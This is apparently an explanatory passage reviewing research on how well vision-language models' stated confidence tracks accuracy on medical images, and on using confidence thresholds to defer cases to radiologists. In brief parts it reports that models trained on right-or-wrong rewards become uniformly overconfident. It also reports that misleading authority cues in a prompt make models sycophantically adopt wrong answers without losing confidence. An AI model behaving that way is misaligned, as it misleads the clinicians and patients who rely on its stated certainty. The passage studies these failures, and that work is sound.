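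Byun and colleagues measured how common this is on medical images. They asked eight open models 2,012 questions, 20 times each, and agreement exceeded accuracy for all eight, by 19 to 34 percentage points. Qwen3-VL-8B's most common answer to a question made up 94% of its responses on average, but was right for only 60.5% of questions. Even if the model gave the same answer all 20 times to every question it got right, its most common answer must have averaged at least 86% of responses on the questions it got wrong.

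Newer commercial models repeat their mistakes too. Gemini 3 Pro's answers to the ultrasound cases were highly consistent, and a majority vote of 20 answers lowered its score from 70 to 68 cases, probably because it tended to repeat its wrong answers. In the portrait test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed only 1.5% of its answers when the prompt was repeated, although its balanced accuracy implies that it misjudged at least 8% of the portraits. Most of those wrong answers would therefore have stayed the same, though a higher temperature might have made more of them change.

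*Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) reports that when a model's reasoning leads confidently to a wrong hypothesis, no adjustment based only on the reasoning in that single answer removes the error.

### Whether the stated score adds information

The hybrid score in Han and colleagues' study is the majority share multiplied by stated confidence, so comparing it with the majority share alone directly tests whether stated confidence adds anything to agreement. The hybrid had a higher AUROC for all four models, by 0.008 for Claude, 0.027 for GPT-5, 0.036 for Gemini and 0.052 for GPT-4o. Stated confidence therefore seems to add a little, even for Gemini, whose first stated score was almost useless alone. But the researchers devised the hybrid on the same 94 cases, and the gains are small compared with the uncertainty in each figure, so they might disappear on new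 cases.

Results were less consistent across the models Byun and colleagues tested. On open-ended questions, stated confidence had a higher AUROC than agreement between repeated answers for Qwen3-VL-8B (0.71 versus 0.64), but a lower one for InternVL3-8B (0.61 versus 0.76).

There is also evidence that stated confidence adds information beyond token probabilities, as Kumaran and colleagues found for Gemma, but this evidence comes from text tasks. Hsiao had four GPT models judge summaries of articles and compared their scores with experts' ratings. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, stated scores came steadily closer to the experts' ratings, while scores calculated from token probabilities did not improve steadily. The models gave their stated scores with the help of a prompt that warned them about overconfidence and made them argue for both answers.

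The stated score is therefore worth keeping alongside the other signals, but the evidence doesn't support a fixed rule for how much weight to give it. A hospital would have to compare the signals on its own images, with the exact model it plans to use.

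## Attempts to make stated confidence more accurate

Researchers have tried to make stated confidence more accurate by changing the prompt, rescaling the scores afterwards or retraining the model. Rescaling removes most of the overconfidence if there are enough past cases with known answers. Getting a model to state lower confidence when it is wrong than when it is right is much harder, and the training methods that achieve this lose much of their benefit on new sets of images.

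### Why the scores are too high

One explanation is that developers test their models in ways that reward guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing is always the better strategy. Of the ten widely used benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

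"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target, t, in each question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer earns one point, and "I don't know" earns zero. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9, which is above zero only when p is above 90%.

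This argument explains guessing better than it explains high confidence scores, because the benchmarks ignore any score the model states. An experiment on medical images comes closer to explaining the scores. In *Separating Capability from Confidence*, Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models, Qwen3-VL-2B and MedGemma 1.5-4B, which have about 2 and 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They used questions from SLAKE, a collection of questions about medical scans. The reward depended on giving the right answer in the right format, not on the stated confidence. Accuracy rose from 44% to 64% for Qwen and from 48% to 68% for MedGemma. In the training run whose scores the researchers examined in detail, Qwen then stated 100% confidence on 1,060 of 1,061 test questions, and MedGemma did so on all of them.

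Earlier training on ordinary text seems to do less harm. If a model's likely answers were consistently too probable, lowering those probabilities would reduce its training error, so training corrects the excess. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards, the probabilities of the options A to D closely matched the model's accuracy. Afterwards they matched it less closely. These are token probabilities, and stated confidence may behave differently.

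Human preferences are another possible cause. Developers often have people compare answers, train a second model to predict their ratings, and use its predictions as the reward. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so the reward favours sounding sure. Text models do hedge too rarely. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no expression of doubt. Wrong answers were hardly more likely to contain a hedge when the question left out what it was referring to and the model had to guess (27.3% against 22.3%, a difference that could be chance). But a model trained only on right-or-wrong grading might behave the same way, so these figures don't show that human raters are responsible.

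A model may also answer from patterns it learned from text and rely too little on the image. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, argue that this is why models confidently report objects that an image doesn't contain. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) looks at the fifth of answers least sensitive to the image. For most of the models, 25% to 30% of these answers on HallusionBench, a general image test, were wrong despite above-median token probability. On POPE, another such test, the share was 5% to 15%. Those shares alone don't establish that ignoring the image causes overconfidence, because answers that depend on the image can also be confidently wrong.

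Presenting the same problem as an image and as text gives a more direct comparison. Xuan and colleagues did this with IsoBench, a non-medical test in which a mathematical function, for example, can appear as a graph or as an equation. Expected calibration error (ECE) was higher with images for most models:

| Model | ECE, images | ECE, text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.431 | 0.200 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.216 | 0.131 |
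| o4-mini | 0.110 | 0.058 |
| o3 | 0.037 | 0.081 |

On the mathematics problems alone, Qwen's expected calibration error was 0.353 with images and 0.008 with text. Models were much more accurate on those problems when they were presented as text, which explains part of the difference. The exception was o3, whose calibration was not worse with images.

### Better prompts and larger models

Changing the prompt takes the least effort. Xuan and colleagues tried prompting the model twice. The model first describes the image in detail and rates its confidence in the description. It then solves the problem and rates its confidence in the answer, taking the earlier rating into account. On IsoBench, this lowered ECE from 0.467 to 0.424 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 0.431 to 0.365 for the 72B version. A simpler method, asking the model to rate its finished answer in a second message, gave 0.436 and 0.402.

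The larger model's accuracy rose from 53.7% to 57.0%, which probably accounts for about half of its improvement in calibration. If nearly all its calibration error was overconfidence, its average confidence fell by only about three points. Its ECE on the game problems was still 0.664. Choosing a different model made far more difference than changing the prompt, since o3 had an ECE of 0.037 with an ordinary request.

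Larger models were not reliably better calibrated in Byun and colleagues' tests on medical images. The table shows the overconfidence gap in percentage points, with accuracy in brackets:

| Model family | 2B | 7B or 8B | 32B to 38B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | +29.8 (56.2%) | +33.8 (60.5%) | +30.4 (65.1%) |
| InternVL3 | +22.0 (55.4%) | +19.2 (61.8%) | +21.8 (54.9%) |
| LLaVA-NeXT | – | +20.6 (43.4%) | +27.9 (47.2%) |

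Confidence in the table means agreement between 20 repeated answers, so it is only indirect evidence about stated confidence. For Qwen3-VL, accuracy and agreement both rose by nine points from the smallest model to the largest, so the gap between them stayed the same.

The researchers tested different ways of prompting the 7B and 8B models to state their confidence. They tried step-by-step reasoning, a warning about punishment for mistakes, words instead of numbers, and a second message asking for the score. None of these consistently improved calibration. Asking for several guesses helped, but on open-ended questions it lowered ECE only from 0.419 to 0.356.

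### Rescaling the scores

Rescaling converts each stated confidence score to a more accurate one without changing the model or the prompt. It involves collecting past answers, checking which were right, and fitting a curve from stated confidence to accuracy. The method needs only the scores and the outcomes, so a hospital can use it with a commercial model.

Platt scaling uses an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

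new confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × c + b))

Suppose a model has read 100 wrist X-rays. It stated 95% confidence on 50 of them and got 35 right, and stated 80% on the other 50 and got 25 right. Its accuracy was therefore 70% at the higher score and 50% at the lower one. Setting a to 5.65 and b to −4.52 makes the curve pass through both points:

| Stated confidence | 5.65 × c − 4.52 | New confidence |
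|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.85 | 70% |
| 90% | 0.57 | 64% |
| 80% | 0 | 50% |
| 70% | −0.57 | 36% |

On these 100 cases, ECE falls from 0.275 to 0. The curve also gives new values for scores the model hasn't used yet, such as 90%, but these are reliable only if accuracy follows the same curve. With more than two different scores, the curve usually can't pass through every point, so researchers choose the a and b that fit best overall.

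Temperature scaling adjusts confidence using a single number, T, which is unrelated to the temperature setting that controls how random a model's answers are. It converts confidence to log-odds, ln(c / (1 − c)), divides by T, and converts the result back. With T set to 3, 95% becomes 73% and 80% becomes 61%. A score of 50% stays at 50%, and higher scores never fall below it, so this method can't correct a model that states 80% confidence and is right only 40% of the time.

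Neither method changes how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Platt scaling (with a positive *a*) and temperature scaling are both strictly increasing, so they preserve the order of the scores and any ties, which leaves AUROC unchanged. In the wrist example, rescaling lowers ECE to 0, but AUROC stays at 0.60.

Byun and colleagues found the same pattern on real answers. Averaged over the 7B and 8B models, Platt scaling lowered the ECE of stated confidence from 0.243 to 0.038 on questions with fixed answer options, and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open-ended ones. It did not change AUROC. The remaining error was higher, at about 0.10, when the researchers used bins with equal numbers of answers, although some of that may be chance because each bin held few answers.

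A hospital could also fit one curve for "fracture" answers and another for "no fracture" answers. This can change how answers rank by confidence, because a "fracture" at 90% might become 60% while a "no fracture" at 85% becomes 80%. It would correct a model whose confidence depends mostly on which answer it gives, but the hospital would have to refit both curves for patients with a different fracture rate.

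### Adding a signal that can change the ranking

A method can improve the ranking within one kind of answer only if it uses information that the stated score doesn't contain. Byun and colleagues added a hallucination score, which estimates whether an answer is unsupported by the image. They collected ten answers about the original image and ten about a slightly altered version that showed the same medical findings. The score is based on both how much the answers vary and how the alteration changes them. A higher score means that the model is more likely to have made the answer up.

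They then put stated confidence, c, and the hallucination score, h, into an extended form of Platt scaling:

new confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × c + b × h + d))

In every case they fitted, b was zero or negative, so a higher hallucination score never raised confidence. With invented values of 4 for a, −2 for b and −2 for d, two answers can change places:

| Answer | Stated confidence | Hallucination score | New confidence |
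|---|---|---|---|
| First X-ray | 90% | 1.0 | 40% |
| Second X-ray | 80% | 0.2 | 69% |

The method raised AUROC by an average of 5.3 points across all eight models. The gain was largest for stated confidence on open-ended questions, at 10.1 points. On those questions, AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.77 for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 0.61 to 0.74 for InternVL3-8B.

InternVL's gain may come more from the repeated answers than from information about the image, because agreement between 20 answers alone did slightly better than the combination for that model. For Qwen, agreement alone did much worse than the combination, so the combination added something beyond agreement.

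The hallucination score was of little use on questions with fixed options. For yes-or-no answers, using the difference between the token probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead raised AUROC by 0.15 for Qwen and 0.06 for InternVL. This method requires access to the token probabilities.

Fitting the formula on 10 to 25 answers with known outcomes gave most of the benefit, and results stabilised at 100 to 200 answers. Formulas fitted on one of the three question collections worked reasonably well on the other two. But all three contain many simple questions, such as which organ a scan shows, so this is weak evidence that the formulas would work on difficult diagnoses.

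### Training a model to state better scores

Training changes the model itself, so only someone with access to its parameters can do it. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, describe a method called ConRad, which they used on MedGemma-4B. The model looks at chest X-rays, writes the findings section of a report, and rates its confidence in the report from 0 to 10. Another language model then compares the report with a radiologist's and gives it a quality score, s, from 0 to 1. With the confidence rescaled to a value p between 0 and 1, the reward is:

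R = 100 × [s × ln(p) + (1 − s) × ln(1 − p)]

The reward is never positive, and it is closest to zero when the stated confidence p equals the quality score s. For a report with a quality score of 0.3, stating 30% gives −61, while stating 90% gives −164. The reward is a logarithmic version of a proper scoring rule. During training, the model produces several outputs for the same images and learns to favour those with higher rewards. The researchers updated it only on the confidence tokens, so that it would not learn to write different reports.

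After the model was trained on 3,000 examples, the expected calibration error (ECE) of its confidence scores for reports fell from 0.642 to 0.106, and the scores' correlation with report quality rose from 0.14 to 0.43. Average report quality hardly changed, going from 0.257 to 0.252. However, the original model's reports averaged 0.283 when the prompt didn't ask for confidence, so asking for it seems to have made the reports slightly worse.

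The model was less successful at rating individual sentences. ECE fell from 0.438 to 0.239, and AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.63. The model gave the maximum score of 10 much less often than before, to only 53 of 6,317 sentences, but the radiologists' reports supported just 64% of those.

On IU-Xray, a collection of chest X-rays that the researchers had not used in training, the ECE of the report scores fell from 0.310 to 0.034. The researchers also asked three raters to judge every sentence in 50 reports. The correlation between the model's confidence and the average rating rose from 0.07 before training to 0.27 after. This supports the automatic results only weakly, because a correlation of 0.27 in 50 reports could be due to chance.

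Zhao and colleagues instead trained general models to state lower confidence when an object was harder to see. They added random noise to the object in question and left the rest of the picture intact. The target confidence was 100% for an untouched object and fell as the noise increased. The weakness is that the target depends only on the noise, even though a model may recognise a blurred steak correctly or misidentify a clear one.

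Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, based their targets on how often the model was actually right. They prepared four versions of each medical question:

| | Original answer options | Altered answer options |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | Nothing changed | Options shuffled, wrong ones replaced |
| Black image | Image removed | Both changes |

They collected ten answers to each version. If the model was right eight times with the original image and three times with a black one, its target confidence was 80% for the first version and 30% for the second. Training then combined four aims:

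- A Brier-style penalty moves confidence towards the share of right answers.
- An "anchor" penalty moves it towards 50%, to prevent the model from using only extreme scores.
- An alignment penalty makes the difference in confidence between two versions match the difference in accuracy, which is 50 points in this example.
- A final penalty discourages changes to the answers themselves.

The researchers trained MedGemma-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B on 4,000 questions from OmniMedVQA, a large collection of multiple-choice questions about medical images. They then tested the models on other questions from the same collection and on two collections not used in training, PMC-VQA and the much harder MedXpertQA.

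| Model and test | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, OmniMedVQA | 0.146 | 0.184 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| MedGemma, PMC-VQA | 0.445 | 0.097 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| MedGemma, MedXpertQA | 0.656 | 0.184 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2-VL, OmniMedVQA | 0.381 | 0.136 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2-VL, PMC-VQA | 0.504 | 0.058 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2-VL, MedXpertQA | 0.790 | 0.314 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

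The scores separated right from wrong answers very well on new questions from the training collection, moderately well on PMC-VQA, and no better than chance on MedXpertQA. MedGemma's lower ECE on MedXpertQA therefore came only from stating lower confidence. It got 23% of those questions right, so stating 42% every time would have produced the same ECE.

The anchor may explain why MedGemma's ECE rose on OmniMedVQA. If λ is the weight on the Brier-style penalty and 1 − λ is the weight on the anchor, the two together are smallest when:

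confidence = λ × p + (1 − λ) × 0.5

Here p is the true chance of being right. The researchers set λ to 0.2 for MedGemma, so these two penalties alone would keep every score between 40% and 60%. The alignment penalty spreads the scores out, but it may not fully undo this effect. MedGemma was right on about 80% of the OmniMedVQA questions, so scores near 50% would be too low for many of them.

Comparing the four versions helped MedGemma more than Qwen. Without the alignment penalty, MedGemma's AUROC on OmniMedVQA fell by about a fifth, while Qwen's fell only from 0.88 to 0.84. ConfTuner, an earlier method that uses a Brier-style penalty without the altered versions, had already reached 0.86 for Qwen. Without the penalty for changing answers, both models' accuracy on PMC-VQA fell by 15 to 16 points.

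### Keeping the answer and the score separate

Xie and colleagues object to training a model's answers and its confidence at the same time because they think the two aims can interfere with each other and push confidence scores towards 0% and 100%. They tested RLCR, which gives one point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier penalty for the stated confidence. After this training, both of their models gave only two confidence scores on the SLAKE test, 0% and 100%.

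The Brier penalty is a proper scoring rule, so it doesn't itself favour extreme scores. Extreme scores more likely come from how the model learns, since it can only be rewarded for scores it tries, as with the text model that Wang, Luo and colleagues trained. ConRad avoids part of the objection by training only the confidence tokens. Senoglu and colleagues use one penalty to protect the answers and another to discourage extreme scores.

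Xie and colleagues' own method, DualRead, doesn't use the stated score at all. It works in four steps:

1. They train the model only to answer correctly, then make no further changes to it.
2. A small added network reads the model's internal state just before it answers, and estimates whether it will get the question right.
3. Further small networks read the state after the answer, together with the parts of the image representation most similar to that answer, and estimate whether the answer is right.
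4. Temperature scaling adjusts both estimates, and the method averages their log-odds. Estimates of 60% and 90%, for example, combine to 79%.

The added networks can't affect the answers, so accuracy stays the same. But a hospital can't use the method on a commercial model whose internal states are hidden.

The table compares AUROC on SLAKE, the source of the training questions, with average AUROC on six other collections. VL-Calibration trains a model to state separate confidence scores for its visual perception and its reasoning. SAPLMA is an earlier, simpler way to read a model's internal state.

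| Confidence score | Qwen, SLAKE | Qwen, six others | MedGemma, SLAKE | MedGemma, six others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, trained on answers only | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Stated, RLCR | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Stated, VL-Calibration | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Internal state, SAPLMA | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Internal state, DualRead | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.65 |

On SLAKE, the internal state contained a lot of information about whether the answer was right, but the stated score contained almost none. Most of the internal state's advantage disappeared on the other collections. For MedGemma, VL-Calibration's stated scores did about as well as DualRead on those collections, and SAPLMA did slightly better than both. DualRead's ECE for Qwen rose from 0.031 on SLAKE to 0.217 on the others. Before any of this training, Qwen had an AUROC of 0.70 on the six collections,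 although it got fewer questions right and its score came from the probabilities of the possible confidence values.

Repeating the question can work about as well as DualRead on unfamiliar images, but it takes much more computation. On VQA-RAD, one of the six datasets, agreement across eight answers had an AUROC of 0.77 for Qwen, compared with 0.73 for DualRead. For MedGemma, DualRead scored slightly higher, with 0.76 compared with 0.74.

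### Whether confidence responds to the image

A confidence score can have a high AUROC because it reflects which questions are hard, even if it doesn't depend on the image. To test for this, Xie and colleagues took questions the model had answered correctly, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture, and replaced each image with a real one for which the correct answer was different. They kept only the cases in which the model answered incorrectly for the new image, and measured how often its confidence was higher for the original. Ties counted as half, so a score that doesn't depend on the image would get 0.5.

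On SLAKE, DualRead scored 0.78 for Qwen and 0.82 for MedGemma. The stated confidences of the models trained only on answers scored 0.52 and 0.50, as expected, since nearly all of them were 100%. RLCR was barely better, at 0.53 for both. When the model repeated its original answer for the new image, DualRead scored 0.74 and 0.79. On the six other collections, its scores on the main version of the test fell to 0.62 and 0.63.

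The swap keeps the question the same, so identifying hard questions doesn't help. DualRead's results on this test are well below its AUROC of 0.95 on SLAKE, which suggests that part of its success on SLAKE comes from identifying difficult types of question.

Stated confidence can also depend little on what the model has written about the image. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, tested Qwen3-VL-4B on mathematics problems with pictures. When they replaced the model's description of the picture with a different one, its confidence barely changed in about 40% of comparisons. When the model's reasoning included expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me recheck", its confidence moved by no more than two percentage points in 78.5% of cases and showed no general tendency to fall.

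A version of the same model trained with VL-Calibration responded even less to its own description, and its confidence barely changed in 82% to 90% of comparisons. When Yang and colleagues hid all the written reasoning from either model, its confidence was higher than when they hid three quarters of it. An 8B version of VL-Calibration had an ECE of only 0.081, but it was more confident without access to its own reasoning than with it.

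The scores may still be informative despite these results. A model that can't see its reasoning can still use the question and the picture, so its score may be an estimate of how often it gets problems of that kind right. Such an estimate can be well calibrated on average and still miss an error the model has just made.

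## When a model's confidence should send a case to a human reader

A hospital can use a confidence score in two ways. Its software can pass cases that score below a threshold to a radiologist, which researchers call deferral. Or a radiologist can read every case with the model's answer and score on the screen. Deferral leaves radiologists fewer cases to read, but nobody checks the model's confident answers, so deferral depends much more on how well the score tracks accuracy.

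### The deferral rule

Let p be the probability that the model's answer to a case is right, and h the probability that a human reader would be right about the same case. An error costs L and a human reading costs r:

expected cost of acting on the model's answer = L × (1 − p)

expected cost of deferring = r + L × (1 − h)

Deferring to a human reader is cheaper when p < h − r/L, where p and h are the model's and the human's chances of being right, r is the cost of a reading, and L is the cost of an error. Suppose an error costs 100, a reading costs 5, and the human is right 90% of the time. Deferring then costs 15 on average, with 5 for the reading and 10 for the human's errors. The model's answer costs more than 15 on average whenever its chance of being right is below 85%, so the hospital should defer those cases. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) proves the equivalent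 rule for systems that pass cases from one classifier to another.

The rule requires the true value of p, but the hospital has only the model's stated confidence. If a model always states 90% confidence, which is above the threshold, the rule sends no cases to a human reader. If that model is right 55% of the time, using it costs 45 per case, three times as much as having the human read everything.

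The threshold moves with the human's accuracy and the price of a reading:

| Human accuracy | Cost of a reading | Defer below |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 85% |
| 90% | 20 | 70% |
| 98% | 5 | 93% |
| 70% | 5 | 65% |

A reading might cost 20 in a department with no spare time, where each extra case delays another patient. A higher cost per error raises the threshold, but never above the human reader's accuracy. For example, at 1,000 per error and 5 per reading, the threshold is 89.5%.

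Missing a fracture usually does more harm than a false alarm, and then one threshold isn't enough. Say a missed fracture costs 200 and a false alarm 50, and the human is right 90% of the time whether or not the wrist is broken. For an answer of "no fracture", the hospital should defer when:

200 × (1 − p) > 5 + 0.1 × [50p + 200 × (1 − p)]

The calculation gives a confidence threshold of about 95% for accepting an answer of "no fracture" without a human reader, and about 62% for "fracture". A hospital could therefore act on a "fracture" answer with a stated confidence of 70% but still send a "no fracture" answer with a stated confidence of 90% to a radiologist.

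### Risk–coverage curves

Coverage is the share of cases the model answers rather than defers, and risk is the error rate among those cases. To draw a risk–coverage curve, researchers rank the answers from most to least confident and plot the error rate as they include more of them. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) traces the idea of withholding doubtful predictions to Chow in 1970 and credits Geifman and El-Yaniv with formalising these curves for deep neural networks in 2017.

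The three imaginary models that each read ten wrists and got six right produce very different curves. Model B gave 90 to five right answers, and 60 to one right answer and four wrong ones. Models A and C each gave every answer the same score. The table assumes that the software chooses at random among tied answers:

| Coverage | Risk, model B | Risk, models A and C |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 40% |
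| 60% | 13% | 40% |
| 80% | 30% | 40% |
| 100% | 40% | 40% |

Papers often reduce the curve to the area under it (AURC), which is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Averaged over the ten possible levels, it is about 0.14 for model B and 0.40 for each of the other two. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) normalises the area in a way that gives somewhat larger values than some other conventions.

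The area also shrinks when a model makes fewer mistakes. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), which describes a medical system that outputs probabilities for its decisions, reports that the area fell from 0.2474 for a baseline to 0.0126 on a task where an image can have several correct labels. Some of that drop may come from better answers rather than better confidence estimates.

A risk–coverage curve shows the average risk of the cases a model keeps, while the deferral rule applies to each case separately. At 60% coverage, model B's answers have an average 87% chance of being right, above the 85% threshold. But the sixth answer has only a 20% chance, so the hospital should have deferred that case to a human reader.

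The curve also indicates how hard the deferred cases were. In *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026), two ordinary image classifiers identified brain tumours on MRI. Withholding the most uncertain 5% of cases raised accuracy on the rest from about 96% to 98%. This implies the classifiers were right on roughly 62% to 66% of the withheld cases. With the illustrative costs, handing those cases to a human is worthwhile only if the human gets more than about 67% to 71% of them right.

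### Scores a hospital can correct and scores it can't

Overconfidence does little harm if a model states higher confidence on the cases it is more likely to get right, because the hospital can raise the threshold below which cases go to a human reader. Two models might each be right on 70% of cases. The first states 99% confidence on half the cases and gets 95% of those right, and states 90% on the other half and gets 45% right. A threshold of 95% would send that second half to a reader. The other model states 90% on every case, so no threshold can pick out the cases it is more likely to get wrong.

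| Model | Cost per case, deferring below 85 | Cost per case, best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| States 99 or 90 | 30 | 10 |
| Always states 90 | 30 | 15 |

At the original threshold, neither model defers any cases. Once the hospital has checked some past cases, it can raise the first model's threshold to 95. The model then answers half the cases, with an expected loss of 5 per case, and a human reads the rest, with a loss of 15 per case. With the second model, the hospital can only act on every answer or defer every case. Deferring every case is better here, but then the model saves no work. If the second model were right 88% of the time, acting on every answer would be better, with an expected loss of 12 per case, but the hospital would still have no way to pick out the model's mistakes.

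Dang and colleagues note that shifting all the scores to match average accuracy leaves the risk–coverage curve unchanged, so rescaling wouldn't help the second model.

Moving the threshold requires enough local cases to estimate accuracy near the cut-off. A model that is right 85% of the time at a given score would get 20 out of 20 cases right about 4% of the time, so a perfect record on 20 cases is only just enough evidence that its accuracy at that score is above 85%.

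A single AUROC figure may not show whether the scores are good enough, because it gives pairs of answers far below the threshold the same weight as any others. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues cite a comparison of nine confidence measures on medical image questions, in which the measures differed most among high-confidence answers, the ones a clinician would act on.

The brain-scan results show how a confidence threshold can send the wrong cases to a human reader. If Gemma-4-12B's confidence scores stayed near their averages of 97 for "tumour" and 90.5 for "no tumour", a hospital using a threshold of 95 would send the "no tumour" answers to a reader and act on the "tumour" ones. For the healthy volunteers, it would therefore send every correct answer to a reader and act on every false "tumour" answer.

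### How accurate the human is on deferred cases

In the deferral rule, h is the human's chance of being right about the given case. Using the human's average accuracy instead can make deferral look far better than it is if the cases that are hard for the model are also hard for people.

For example, a radiologist might be right on 97% of easy cases and 62% of hard ones, which averages 90% if 80% of cases are easy. Suppose each error counts as a loss of 100 and each reading by the radiologist as a loss of 5. If a model would be right on 60% of the hard cases, deferring exactly those cases raises the expected loss from 40 to 43 per case (5 for the reading and 38 for errors). Using the radiologist's average accuracy instead would give a loss of 15, making deferral appear to reduce the loss by 25 per case.

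Clinicians were right about 37% of the time on the hardest bone X-rays in Bercovich and Ackerman's study, which גואטה reported. A reading at that accuracy has an expected cost of 5 + 63 = 68, so deferring to one of those clinicians would lower the expected cost only if the model were right less than 32% of the time. But those images were hard for people, and a model may struggle with different ones.

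People and models sometimes have different strengths. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, while the model was better at detecting early scarring of the liver. A human may also know more about the patient. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) gives the example of a doctor who has the medical records when the model has only the chest X-ray. A case that is ambiguous from the image alone may be easy for that doctor.

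Some researchers train a system to choose between the model and the human, using records of both their answers. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) allows the penalties for relying on the model and on the expert to vary from case to case. Training such a system requires human readings of a large set of cases with known outcomes, including cases the model would have handled alone.

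### When the case mix changes

A confidence threshold that works on one group of patients can fail on another. The imaginary wrist model that always states 90% confidence was right in 90% of its "fracture" answers when half the wrists were broken, but in only half of them when one wrist in ten was. Among 1,000 patients with that lower fracture rate, acting on the model's 180 "fracture" answers costs 9,000, compared with 2,700 if a human who is still right 90% of the time reads them. The threshold sends none of them to a human, because the model's stated confidence hasn't changed. A detector's "AI" answers are also wrong more often where fakes are rare.

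*Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) sets its thresholds on images kept separate from the test images. Some thresholds aim for a chosen coverage, meaning the share of cases the model answers, and others aim for a chosen share of correct answers among its positive or negative results. These aims conflict when the mix of patients changes. A hospital that always defers the tenth of cases with the lowest confidence keeps its workload steady, but it acts on more errors in a week with many difficult cases.

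A hospital may not notice such a change, because nobody reads the cases the model handles alone. A radiologist could read a random one in 50 of them to check whether the model's confident answers were still as accurate. This would cost only 0.1 per case at the illustrative price.

Misleading information in a patient's record can also keep a model's confidence in a wrong answer above the threshold for human review. In *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, misleading cues in the prompt lowered models' accuracy more than their confidence. When the cue appeared to come from an authority, confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. A senior doctor's mistaken note could therefore cause an error and also keep the case from being sent to a human reader.

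### Letting the model decide when to defer

A hospital could tell the model to ask for help when it is unsure, instead of setting a threshold. RadLE 2.0's handover index tests this on radiology cases. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in 17 models, using text-only medical questions in which they replaced the correct answer with an option to decline.

On difficult clinical cases with three wrong options, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about 50% of the time, "I don't know" about 25% and "I need assistance" about 20%. It chose a wrong diagnosis in the rest. GPT-4o chose "None of the above" only 30% of the time.

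"None of the above" and "I don't know" differ slightly in meaning. "None of the above" was a correct answer, whereas a model that was confident in a wrong diagnosis would be unlikely to choose "I don't know". But a hospital would want the case deferred either way, and the wording changed how often that would happen by a factor of two. A confidence threshold in the hospital's own software is easier to check and adjust.

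### Radiologists who see the model's advice

When a human reads every case, the model's confidence matters only through its effect on the reader. Song and colleagues studied this effect in *Radiology* in August 2026. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases from X-rays, CT, MRI or PET with help from either GPT-5 or GPT-4o. GPT-5 received clinical information and a radiologist's written description of the images, and was right in 76% of cases. GPT-4o received the same clinical information with the images instead of the description, and was right in 27%.

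The setups used different models as well as different inputs, so we can't attribute all of the higher accuracy to the written descriptions. The more accurate setup also couldn't reduce the number of readings, because a radiologist had to look at the images before the model could answer.

RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, a software vendor's summary, adds that the readers first diagnosed the cases unaided and saw the model's suggestion and its reasons only in a second session. The researchers then looked for what was associated with using the advice well. An odds ratio above 1 means that the outcome became more likely as the factor increased:

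| Factor | Outcome | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Model confidence | Successful use of advice | 3.82 |
| Reader expertise | Successful use of advice | 2.06 |
| Quality of the model's reasons | Rejecting a right suggestion | 0.79 |
| Quality of the model's reasons | Accepting a wrong suggestion | 1.71 |
| Reader expertise | Accepting a wrong suggestion | 0.54 |
| Reader's own confidence | Accepting a wrong suggestion | 0.80 |

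In one case, the model wrongly suggested synovial sarcoma, a soft-tissue cancer, for a 50-year-old woman with a mass in her chest wall. Its reasons scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of the five readers accepted the suggestion. In another case, the model correctly diagnosed a diabetic man with mucormycosis, a fungal lung infection, and its reasons scored 5. Three of the five readers had been wrong at first, but all five were right after seeing the advice. The well-written reasons therefore helped readers correct their mistakes in the second case, but led most of them to accept a wrong diagnosis in the first.

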